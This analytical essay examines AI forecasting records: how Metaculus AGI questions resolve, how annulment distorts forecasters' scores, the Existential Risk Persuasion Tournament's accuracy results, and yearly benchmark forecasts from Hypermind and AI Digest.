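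Median forecast dates are also earlier for single tests than for the bundles. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows under 30 minutes of play, while the weakly general question allows 100 hours. Yet the median for the harder version was February 2026 when checked in August 2025, and the weakly general question still had a median in 2028 in June 2026. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029 in October 2025, while the stricter bundle had a median of April 2033 in February 2026. Part of each gap may come from who took part, since only 61 people had forecast the game and 175 the Turing test. But the bundles also require somebody to combine the abilities in one system, run every test on it and publish the results.

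### How the median moved

In July 2023, Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. The median was at one point as early as 18 October 2025, according to the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. Both dates passed with the question still open.

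| Date of the estimate | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 5 June 2026 | 30 May 2028 | – |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Metaculus's most recent forecast for weakly general AI had a median of 3 September 2027 and a wide spread, with a 25% chance of a date before 23 September 2026 and a 25% chance of one after 1 November 2029. For general AI, the middle 50% of the forecast distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

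These movements are hard to interpret as changes of opinion about AI. The median for general AI moved three years later between February 2025 and February 2026, a year in which AI systems improved quickly, and then more than two years earlier after Metaculus recorded it in June 2026. Forecasters may have changed their minds about the pace of progress, whether anyone will build the robot demonstration, or how strictly administrators will read the rules. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight in its median, so the figure can move because different people are forecasting. Questions about dates also create their own incentives, which a later section covers.

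The history of the median forecast suggests that the short timelines of 2023 were too short, at least on this question. A forecaster who put most of their probability near January 2026 will score poorly when the question resolves, even if AI systems passed three of the tests on schedule.

### Was the Atari game the only test left?

Blockchain.News reported that on 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, posted that AI had met every milestone for weakly general AI except one classic Atari game. The site's *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) lists the supposed passes: GPT-4.5 on a Loebner-type Turing test, GPT-3 on the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 on the SAT. Mollick returned to the subject in March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert.

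The list names three different models and the rules require one, though a model as good as GPT-4.5 could probably match GPT-3 on Winograd schemas and GPT-4 on school mathematics. The SAT rule is a bigger problem. Companies train their models on web text that probably contains more than ten SAT exams, so a strict administrator could reject nearly every commercial model. Blockchain.News also describes the SAT result as about 75% accuracy, whereas the rules refer to the 75th percentile of students.

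*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* makes the same claim that only the Atari game is left, but describes the Turing test as two hours long, which is the length in the stricter question. It also names WinoGrande, a later and larger set of problems modeled on the Winograd schemas. Even people who write about these questions can mix up their rules.

The Turing test is the most doubtful of the claimed passes. In May 2023 the LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argued that it was the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it, and a chatbot also has to hide its strengths, since a person who instantly recites Norway's exact population doesn't seem human. The post's author had found that an unpracticed judge could usually spot a bot within two minutes. At the time, Metaculus's forecasters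 gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the criteria by July 2024, which the author could hardly imagine and which did not happen. One commenter replied that full automation of AI research by then would lead to a pass, but the author found that even harder to imagine.

### A contest that no longer exists

The Loebner Prize began in 1991. In the 2018 finals, four judges each questioned a bot and a person side by side in 25-minute rounds. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver, and none ever did. In 2019, the contest's last year, the organizers dropped this format and had members of the public chat with bots that they knew to be bots.

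Because the question refers to a test "of the type" that would win the medal, it can still be resolved now that the contest has ended, but nobody runs such a test every year and announces a result. The organizers also changed their rules, giving judges five minutes in 2008 and 25 from 2010. Accounts of the silver medal differ on whether the program only had to pass as human or also had to convince judges that the person was the machine. To accept a substitute, Metaculus's administrators would have to decide how long the conversations should last, how expert the judges should be, and whether the judges may know anything about the human participants, and each decision could change the answer by years.

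Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* depends on the same medal. Its 791 forecasters gave a median probability of 60%. By December 2024 the question had closed to new forecasts but had not been resolved. With no contest to consult, the administrators could accept a substitute test or resolve the question as ambiguous, which would leave all 791 forecasts unscored.

### What annulment does to a record

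Annulling a question can greatly change how two forecasters compare, even though neither gains or loses points on it. Suppose a forecaster with the slow view gives the silver test 10% and one with the fast view gives it 60%. On a second question, about another AI milestone that does happen, they give 30% and 80%.

| How the silver question ends | Slow view, average Brier score | Fast view, average Brier score |
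|---|---|---|
| Resolves no | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Annulled or ambiguous | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Resolves yes | 0.65 | 0.10 |

If no system came close to passing the test, the person with the slow view was right and would have scored 0.01. Annulment removes that success and leaves only the failure, so two nearly equal records become very unequal. Annulment would hurt the person with the fast view in the same way if a system had passed and administrators couldn't agree that the test was proper.

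Annulment also changes the probability that an honest forecaster should report. If *a* is the chance of annulment and *q* is the chance of yes *given* that the question gets an answer, someone who reports *r* expects a Brier penalty of

(1 − *a*) × [(*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)]

which is smallest when *r* equals *q*. Imagine a forecaster who sees a 20% chance that AI clearly passes a test, a 30% chance that it passes in a disputed way and the question is annulled, and a 50% chance that it fails. That forecaster believes AI is as likely as not to pass. The best report, however, is 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29%. Readers who take the 29% as a judgment about AI will think the forecaster more skeptical than is the case.

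Metaculus annuls some forecasts by design. In one conditional pair, 15 people forecast the date of general AI twice, once assuming that three AI labs would constrain their models' capabilities before 2026 and once assuming that they wouldn't. The median dates are May 2030 with the constraints and April 2028 without them. The labs didn't meet the condition, so Metaculus annulled the forecasts that assumed constraints, and nobody will learn whether constraints would have delayed general AI as expected.

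If staff later find that they resolved a competition question wrongly, they can resolve it again, but Metaculus doesn't normally change prizes or official placings it has already announced. A forecaster's official placing may therefore still be based on the wrong resolution.

*How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends settling unclear cases at a probability, such as "75% yes", instead of canceling them. The Brier score is then the average of the penalties for yes and no, weighted 75% and 25%. A 60% forecast on the silver test would score 0.21 and a 10% forecast 0.61, so both people's judgments would stay on the record. The drawback is that an administrator has to choose the 75%. People can also appoint an arbiter, as Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris did for their 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat by the end of 2021. According to *Types of specification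 problems in forecasting*, they found as the deadline approached that they hadn't settled what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant.

### How often questions fail

The best figures on failed questions come from Bosse and colleagues, whose set of 1,499 machine-written questions was described earlier. They hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of the questions by hand, which took about 13 minutes each, and compared the answers with those from their automatic system. The expert annulled three questions because data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped one data series, and the permitted sources had never published the figures needed for the other two.

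The automatic system made four mistakes on the 100 questions. It gave one wrong yes and one wrong no, and it answered two questions that it should have annulled. Its estimated error rate is about 5%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. Over the whole set, it annulled only five questions (0.3%), a tenth of the share that the expert would have annulled. Its main model, Gemini 3 Pro, tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source, and would have annulled none.

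Incorrect resolutions hurt the scores of confident forecasters most. A forecaster who always puts 99% on what really happened would normally have a near-perfect average Brier score of 0.0001. If 2% of questions resolve the wrong way, that average rises to 0.02, and the average log penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.10. Forecasters who put 80% on what really happened lose much less. In AI forecasting, the most confident people hold the strongest views that progress will be fast or slow, so resolution errors distort their records most.

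The rates for AGI questions are probably worse than those for Bosse and colleagues' questions, which all closed within about three months and mostly concerned politics, markets and the law. Metaculus warns that good questions are harder to write the further ahead they look, and the stricter AGI question can stay open until December 2199. The 8% annulment rate across Metaculus's past questions is the more relevant comparison, although it also includes many short-term, simple questions.

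### Titles and fine print

Critics of the AGI questions complain that readers see the title while forecasters work from the rules. A 2023 Lifeboat headline about "human-like AI by 2026" gave no hint that the rules involved an Atari game. After Microsoft researchers wrote of "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, one reader wondered why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI. A forecaster answered that nobody was, because the question concerned only its own criteria. Another participant partly blamed careless readers but thought that platforms should do more to make titles match the rules. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complained more broadly that prediction markets and Metaculus "are constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

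Defenders of the tests argue that a question that relied on people recognizing AGI on sight would never resolve to everyone's satisfaction. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, notes that AI's abilities are now so uneven that different definitions of AGI may be met many years apart. Serious people declared that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

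The creator of Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 linked it to Metaculus's estimate but required agreement among "industry experts" that AI had reached the milestone. One trader bet on no because of the Montezuma's Revenge and unified-system requirements. Another wanted to bet but refused the terms because they considered industry experts biased.

A fixed list of requirements can also be too easy to meet. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve yes if its creator finds it absurd to call the system that settles the stricter question AGI. A handful of traders put the chance at 76%. This is weak evidence, and the resolution depends on one person's feelings, but the worry is reasonable because a system could assemble the model car and pass the exams while being unable to run a company or develop a medicine. Metaculus's weaker question has the opposite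 problem, since it can stay open long after AI has become useful for most office work. Even so, at least one forecaster defended its Atari test, arguing that without it the question would have little to do with AGI.

The checkable list is better for scoring forecasters, because a score needs an outcome that both sides accept. But it is a mistake to quote the resulting date as an answer to the question's title. Separate questions on each ability would better show which forecasters understand AI, because one neglected game couldn't decide the whole result.

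## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, put 172 questions to 169 participants. It ought to measure skill better than the Olympiad bet or the AGI questions, which each depended on a handful of outcomes. Participants forecast developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some due within about two years and others at the end of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. In its report on them, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that specialists and skilled generalists were about equally accurate overall, although the specialists were much more accurate on AI.

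### The two groups

Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that closed within two years. The institute calls an expert a "domain expert" only on questions in their own field, so an AI researcher is a domain expert on AI benchmarks but not on the price of hydrogen.

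Participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. Few changed their minds. The median domain expert ended with a 6% probability of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster with 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The two groups differed most on AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives a median probability of extinction caused by AI of 3% for domain experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

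The experts were an unusual sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant described slow feedback and a team of mostly anonymous usernames. The expert results therefore come from people who were willing to sign up and, in many cases, to keep going for months.

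### Four outcomes in AI

The groups differed most on three benchmarks and on the Olympiad gold medal that AI systems won in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to each outcome.

| Question | What it tests | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
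| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | Proofs for contest problems | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but even they gave only an 8.6% chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold.

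As a sample, the four outcomes slightly favor forecasters who expected fast AI progress. The institute highlighted them because they were surprising, while the 38 resolved questions also included other indicators of AI progress. For the Olympiad question, forecasters predicted the year of the first gold medal, so it could be resolved in 2025 only because an AI won. If none had, a superforecaster who expected gold in 2035 would not yet have received credit.

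### How the groups could tie

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. In a normal distribution, that is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

Standard deviations are needed because the questions use different units, and nobody can average a miss of $3 on hydrogen with a miss of 20 points on a benchmark. The usual remedy is to standardize the scores on each question:

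*z* = (forecaster's score − average score on that question) / standard deviation of scores on that question

A forecaster's overall result is then the average *z* over the questions they answered. This puts hydrogen and benchmark questions on one scale and can rank participants. But it also removes any error that everybody shared, so it can't show that the whole group underestimated AI. If nearly all participants had given Olympiad gold about 2%, the typical participant would have had a *z* of about 0, the same as if nearly all of them had said 98%.

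Domain experts were less accurate than superforecasters on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts. Domain experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which helped their scores on AI and hurt them on climate. The "domain experts" category combines these results, although different people may have made the forecasts in each field.

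Small differences on many other questions can also erase a large lead on four. If each AI outcome is scored as a yes-or-no question that resolved yes, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the domain experts, which gives the experts a total lead of 0.94. Over 34 other questions, the superforecasters can erase that lead by scoring better by an average of 0.028 per question, which is about the difference between forecasting 1% and 17% for an event that doesn't happen. The tournament had many questions about unlikely events, so a modest tendency among the experts to overestimate those probabilities would be enough to erase their lead.

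### One surprise or four?

How strongly do the four AI outcomes favor the domain experts? If they were independent, the ratios in the table multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should then trust the domain experts' view of AI progress 65 times as much as the other group's. That is a shift of 6 bits, compared with the 1 bit Yudkowsky gained from Christiano in their Olympiad bet.

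However, scores on different AI tests tend to rise together, so the four outcomes were not independent. The probability of two events both happening is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Superforecasters gave the MMLU result 7.2% in 2022, but they would surely have given it a much higher probability if they had known the MATH result. Multiplying the original probabilities may therefore count a single mistake about the pace of progress four times.

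In the extreme case, all four outcomes depend only on how fast AI progresses, and Olympiad gold requires the fastest progress. The other three then happen whenever gold does, so the probability of all four equals the probability of gold. That is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the domain experts, a ratio of 3.7. Treating the four outcomes as a single question with the table's typical ratio gives 2.8 instead. Both ratios are near 3 to 1, which would move someone who trusted both groups equally to about 75% in favor of the domain experts.

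The truth is probably between 3 and 65. A common approximation for *n* results with an average correlation of ρ is the effective sample size,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

which is the number of independent results that would carry the same information. Raising the typical ratio of 2.8 to the power of *n*ₑ gives a rough idea of the evidence.

| Correlation between outcomes | Effective number of questions | Evidence for the domain experts |
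|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 11 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 to 1 |

Even a moderate correlation removes most of the apparent evidence, and the forecasts of AI spending are a reason to suspect a strong one. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the participants' forecasts of spending on AI training with those of Epoch AI. Epoch AI expected growth of 34% to 91% a year, superforecasters 6% to 11%, and experts of all kinds 6% to 20%. Some participants argued that training costs had been stable for years, or that companies were cutting back. Someone who expects spending to grow slowly will expect modest gains on every benchmark, and will be wrong about all of them if it grows quickly.

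All these ratios treat each group's figure as if one person had forecast it. But 7.2% and 25% summarize many people's forecasts. Some superforecasters may have been bolder than some domain experts, and perhaps nobody gave all four of their group's probabilities. The evidence favors one group's summary over the other's, but it doesn't follow that a randomly chosen AI expert forecasts AI better than a randomly chosen superforecaster.

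### Losing to "no change"

The institute also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one forecasting no change and the other forecasting that the current trend would continue. Individual participants did not beat either one. A comparison group of college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, answered some of the same questions and scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical graduate at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

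The choice of questions explains much of the algorithms' success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly along a steady trend. When events are rare, "no change" is hard to beat over a short period. Suppose there are 20 independent questions, each about an event with a true probability of 2%. There is a 67% chance that none of the events happens, in which case "no change" gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and beats the best possible forecaster, who says 2% each time and gets 0.0004. If one event happens, the forecaster wins narrowly, with a score of 0.048 against 0.050. Under the log score, "no change" would get an infinite penalty for that one event, so the ranking also depends on which score the organizers choose.

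When Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write forecasting questions, they asked for questions on which a good forecast would be between 5% and 95%, and ruled out those that a forecaster could answer just by looking up an existing forecast. Such rules leave more room for differences in skill to show, but they would also have excluded many of the questions about catastrophes that were the reason for holding the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

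The trend algorithm can be defined in several ways. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 50% in a year. A straight line reaches 80% after another year and an impossible 110% after two. If the odds of a correct answer keep growing at the same rate instead (from 1 to 4, to even, to 4 to 1), the score is also 80% after one year but 94% after two. Whoever builds the baseline must choose the curve, the number of past years to fit and the amount of uncertainty around the result. Each choice affects how skilled the forecasters appear, particularly in AI, where scores change quickly and a benchmark may have only two or three years of history.

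Forecasters of COVID-19 had similar trouble. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that in one comparison, more than two-thirds of models of US cases failed to beat a forecast of no change, and a third failed to beat a straight-line trend. The strength of a baseline also varies with the forecast horizon. When Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) tested forecasts of US deaths, no team beat a simple statistical baseline one week ahead, but some did three and four weeks ahead. Experts can add little to a forecast when the quantity barely changes in a week. AI benchmarks are more like the longer horizon because they can change enormously in two years, so a forecast of no change must have done badly on the four AI outcomes, even though it did well across the whole set.

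Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy more than picking the right people. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than participants' individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend. Taking a median cancels errors that differ from person to person but leaves the errors people share. By the formula for effective sample size, 89 superforecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent people, so adding more superforecasters would not have fixed their forecasts for MATH or the Olympiad.

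### Accuracy today and beliefs about 2100

The tournament's organizers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had written that feedback on existential risk is slow and good proxies for the long run are hard to find. If the most accurate participants had all put the probability of extinction near 1%, or all near 6%, that would have been a useful hint about which estimate to believe.

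The institute split participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Forecasting skill may not transfer from two years to eighty. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for this in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no embarrassing result is coming soon. The same person could therefore forecast less carefully for 2100 than for 2024.

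The near-zero correlation doesn't test whether short-term forecasting skill transfers to long-term questions. Such a test needs accuracy at both horizons, and nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. The institute correlated accuracy on one set of questions with opinions on another. Even if skill does transfer, the correlation could still be near zero if the 38 questions measured skill badly.

There are good reasons to think they did. In the earlier example, an event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. Over 38 independent questions of this kind, the better forecaster finishes ahead only about three times in four, and correlated questions would make the result less reliable. Chance in the accuracy scores also weakens any correlation with them. If it accounts for 70% of the variation in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill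 and beliefs about risk would show up as about 0.16. With the roughly 110 people who remained after the dropouts, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so a study like this would usually miss the relationship.

The 38 questions were enough to reveal large differences in skill, such as the gap between participants and the college graduates. Distinguishing among people who are all fairly skilled takes a longer record. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, an analysis of two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, found that when little is known about past performance, intelligence and other traits measured beforehand help predict who will be accurate. As results accumulate, past performance becomes the better predictor.

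The participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. People who make the same forecasts for 2024 get the same scores, so the results cannot favor one person's view of 2100 over another's. Part of the near-zero correlation was therefore likely before any question resolved, and adding more questions of this kind would not help. For now, the better explanation is that the 38 questions separated participants poorly, though it remains possible that skill does not transfer.

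The groups did differ in accuracy on the four AI outcomes, and the group with the higher estimate of AI risk was more accurate. This is evidence about the speed of AI progress. Someone can expect AI to pass every exam by 2030 and still think extinction very unlikely, because whether capable AI leads to catastrophe also depends on control and human response, which no benchmark covers.

The long-run estimates may also depend on how the institute asked for them. In its survey of the public, asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, produced estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than asking for percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities. But even a small remaining effect would add noise to the long-run estimates used in the correlation.

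One measure of forecasting quality in the tournament did correlate with beliefs about risk. Participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute was testing this "intersubjective accuracy" as an early sign of who would be reliable over long periods. However, it depends on knowledge of the group, and most of the group were superforecasters with low estimates. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it, which would lower their scores whether or not they were right about AI.

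### The questions due in 2030

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. The AI questions include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, the share of people in richer countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. Other questions cover global temperature, renewable electricity, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute wants to learn whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views on extinction, which would be a more relevant comparison than any based on 2024.

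One of the AI questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. It relies on one person's judgment instead of Metaculus's tests involving a robot, exams and a video game, so the answer doesn't have to wait for someone to test a neglected ability. But forecasters have to predict how Bostrom will use the term and whether he will say publicly that AGI exists, as well as what AI will be able to do.

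Superforecasters gave a 1% probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI, and domain experts gave 9%. If he does, the domain experts score 3.2 bits more than the superforecasters, and if he doesn't, the superforecasters score 0.12 bits more. These payoffs are as uneven as those in the Olympiad bet, and the domain experts score higher on average if the true probability is above about 3.7%.

The 9% is the median of five people's estimates. The median for all experts who answered, about a dozen, was 3%, which would cut the credit for a yes from 3.2 bits to 1.6. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that during the tournament the spread of estimates on this question fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among domain experts. In a group of five, one person changing their mind could have caused the increase among domain experts.

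## Yearly forecasts of AI benchmark scores

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were asked to predict MATH and MMLU scores for only two dates, 2024 and 2030. Yearly forecasts reveal errors sooner and let the same people correct them. Although benchmark scores are published numbers, someone still has to decide whose test counts, on what date, and with which tools.

### The Hypermind forecasts

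In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Their forecasts for June 2022 performed as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
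|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected about 52% by 2025. Steinhardt had found even that pace surprisingly fast, but AI had almost reached 52% by 2022. Progress on the altered images was slower than expected. This worried Steinhardt because it suggested that AI was becoming capable faster than it was becoming safe.

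Most of the MATH error depends on a single day. Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, when the previous record was about 7%. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. Using several deadlines limits the effect of such timing. The same group expected only 21% for June 2023, so their underestimate would still have been clear a year later.

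Hypermind's design may also have made the forecasts worse. The prizes came to about $20 per person per question, and the site limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which used a tool without that limit. It gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score for 2026 would be above 50.3%, so the platform doesn't fully explain the surprise.

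Before the 2023 round, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for MATH and MMLU. The best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those forecasts. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, and they gave almost no probability to a score as high as 86.4%. These results are weak evidence that one platform forecasts AI better than another, because they cover only two related benchmarks.

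One forecaster did not answer the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. The question covered only published results, so the other forecasters had to predict OpenAI's release schedule as well as its technology.

In summer 2023, the best score on MATH was about 70%, 80% or 84%, depending on which methods counted. The team that reported 69.6% also had a method that scored about ten points higher, but it didn't count because they had trained it on data that the rules excluded. In August, another team reported 84.3% by letting GPT-4 write and run code. A commenter argued that this shouldn't count either, since a simple script can solve many contest problems by trying every possible answer. Another commenter found nothing in Metaculus's question that excluded it.

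### AI Digest's survey for 2025

The publisher AI Digest ran a similar exercise for 2025, with 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. About half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group leaned towards expecting fast progress. Epoch AI reviewed the results in 2026 with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts rapid progress.

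| Measure | Value given at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
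| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median respondent did much better on benchmarks than Hypermind's forecasters had in 2022. Several of the figures need qualifying, however.

The 40% forecast for FrontierMath was close to the actual score, partly because of how many people happened to answer before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey. Forecasts made before the announcement were far too low, with a median below o3's score of about 24%, while those made afterwards had a median that was somewhat too high.

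OpenAI also reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the organizers refused to count it because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts at each problem, and software engineers don't normally have access to the hidden tests that show which attempt is right. That decision changes the forecasters' measured skill. The median forecast missed by 7.1 points and a forecast of no change from 55% missed by 25.9, which gives the median a skill of 73%. With 71.7% as the baseline, the skill is 23%.

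The forecasts for Cybench started from an outdated score. AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median forecast implied a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Some respondents also gave low forecasts partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

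The RE-Bench question covered seven tasks, but the final score came from Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of them. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could have scored higher if anyone had tested them. For FrontierMath, the starting score for o3 came from OpenAI, but the final score came from Epoch AI's own tests, on which o3 had reached only 18.7%. On Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, traders argued about whether an internal OpenAI score of 32% should count.

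AI Digest changed the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had published its review, which raised the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* used AI Digest as its source and resolved to the range from 70% to 80%. With the earlier figure, it would have resolved to 60% to 70%. OSWorld scores are also hard to compare over time because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data.

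### When the company settles the question

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. They gave median probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from its framework, which annulled the persuasion question.

The remaining question was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for which the median forecast was 30%. In its mid-year report, AI Digest expected to annul this question too, because OpenAI's new framework tracked such risks differently, but it resolved yes. The median respondent's average Brier score over the three settled questions is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. If AI Digest had annulled the question, as it expected to, the average would have been 0.14. The gap between these scores comes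 from how AI Digest interpreted a framework that OpenAI rewrote partway through the year, rather than from any difference in the technology.

### Why the choice of benchmark favors one side

People who write forecasting questions usually choose benchmarks that are hard for current models, because easy ones leave nothing to forecast. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. Scores on such a benchmark have much more room to rise than to fall. If the benchmark also becomes popular, companies train their models to do well on it. Several respondents in AI Digest's survey gave this as a reason for high forecasts on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often puts first in its announcements. Choosing benchmarks this way favors forecasters who expect fast progress.

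The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey that a later section covers, asked experts in November and December 2025 to forecast the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14%. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, but the question counts the best result, so a later, lower score can't undo the 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the large jump in the score came from only two newly solved problems.

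The advantage reverses when scores on a benchmark are near the maximum. On SWE-bench Verified, the models Epoch AI had run had between them solved 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required a single system to solve more problems than all of those models combined. People who expect fast progress also have less to gain near the top, since someone who expects enormous progress and someone who expects a little may both forecast about 90%. Similarly, by 2025 AI systems were scoring about 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, which left almost no room for further progress to show.

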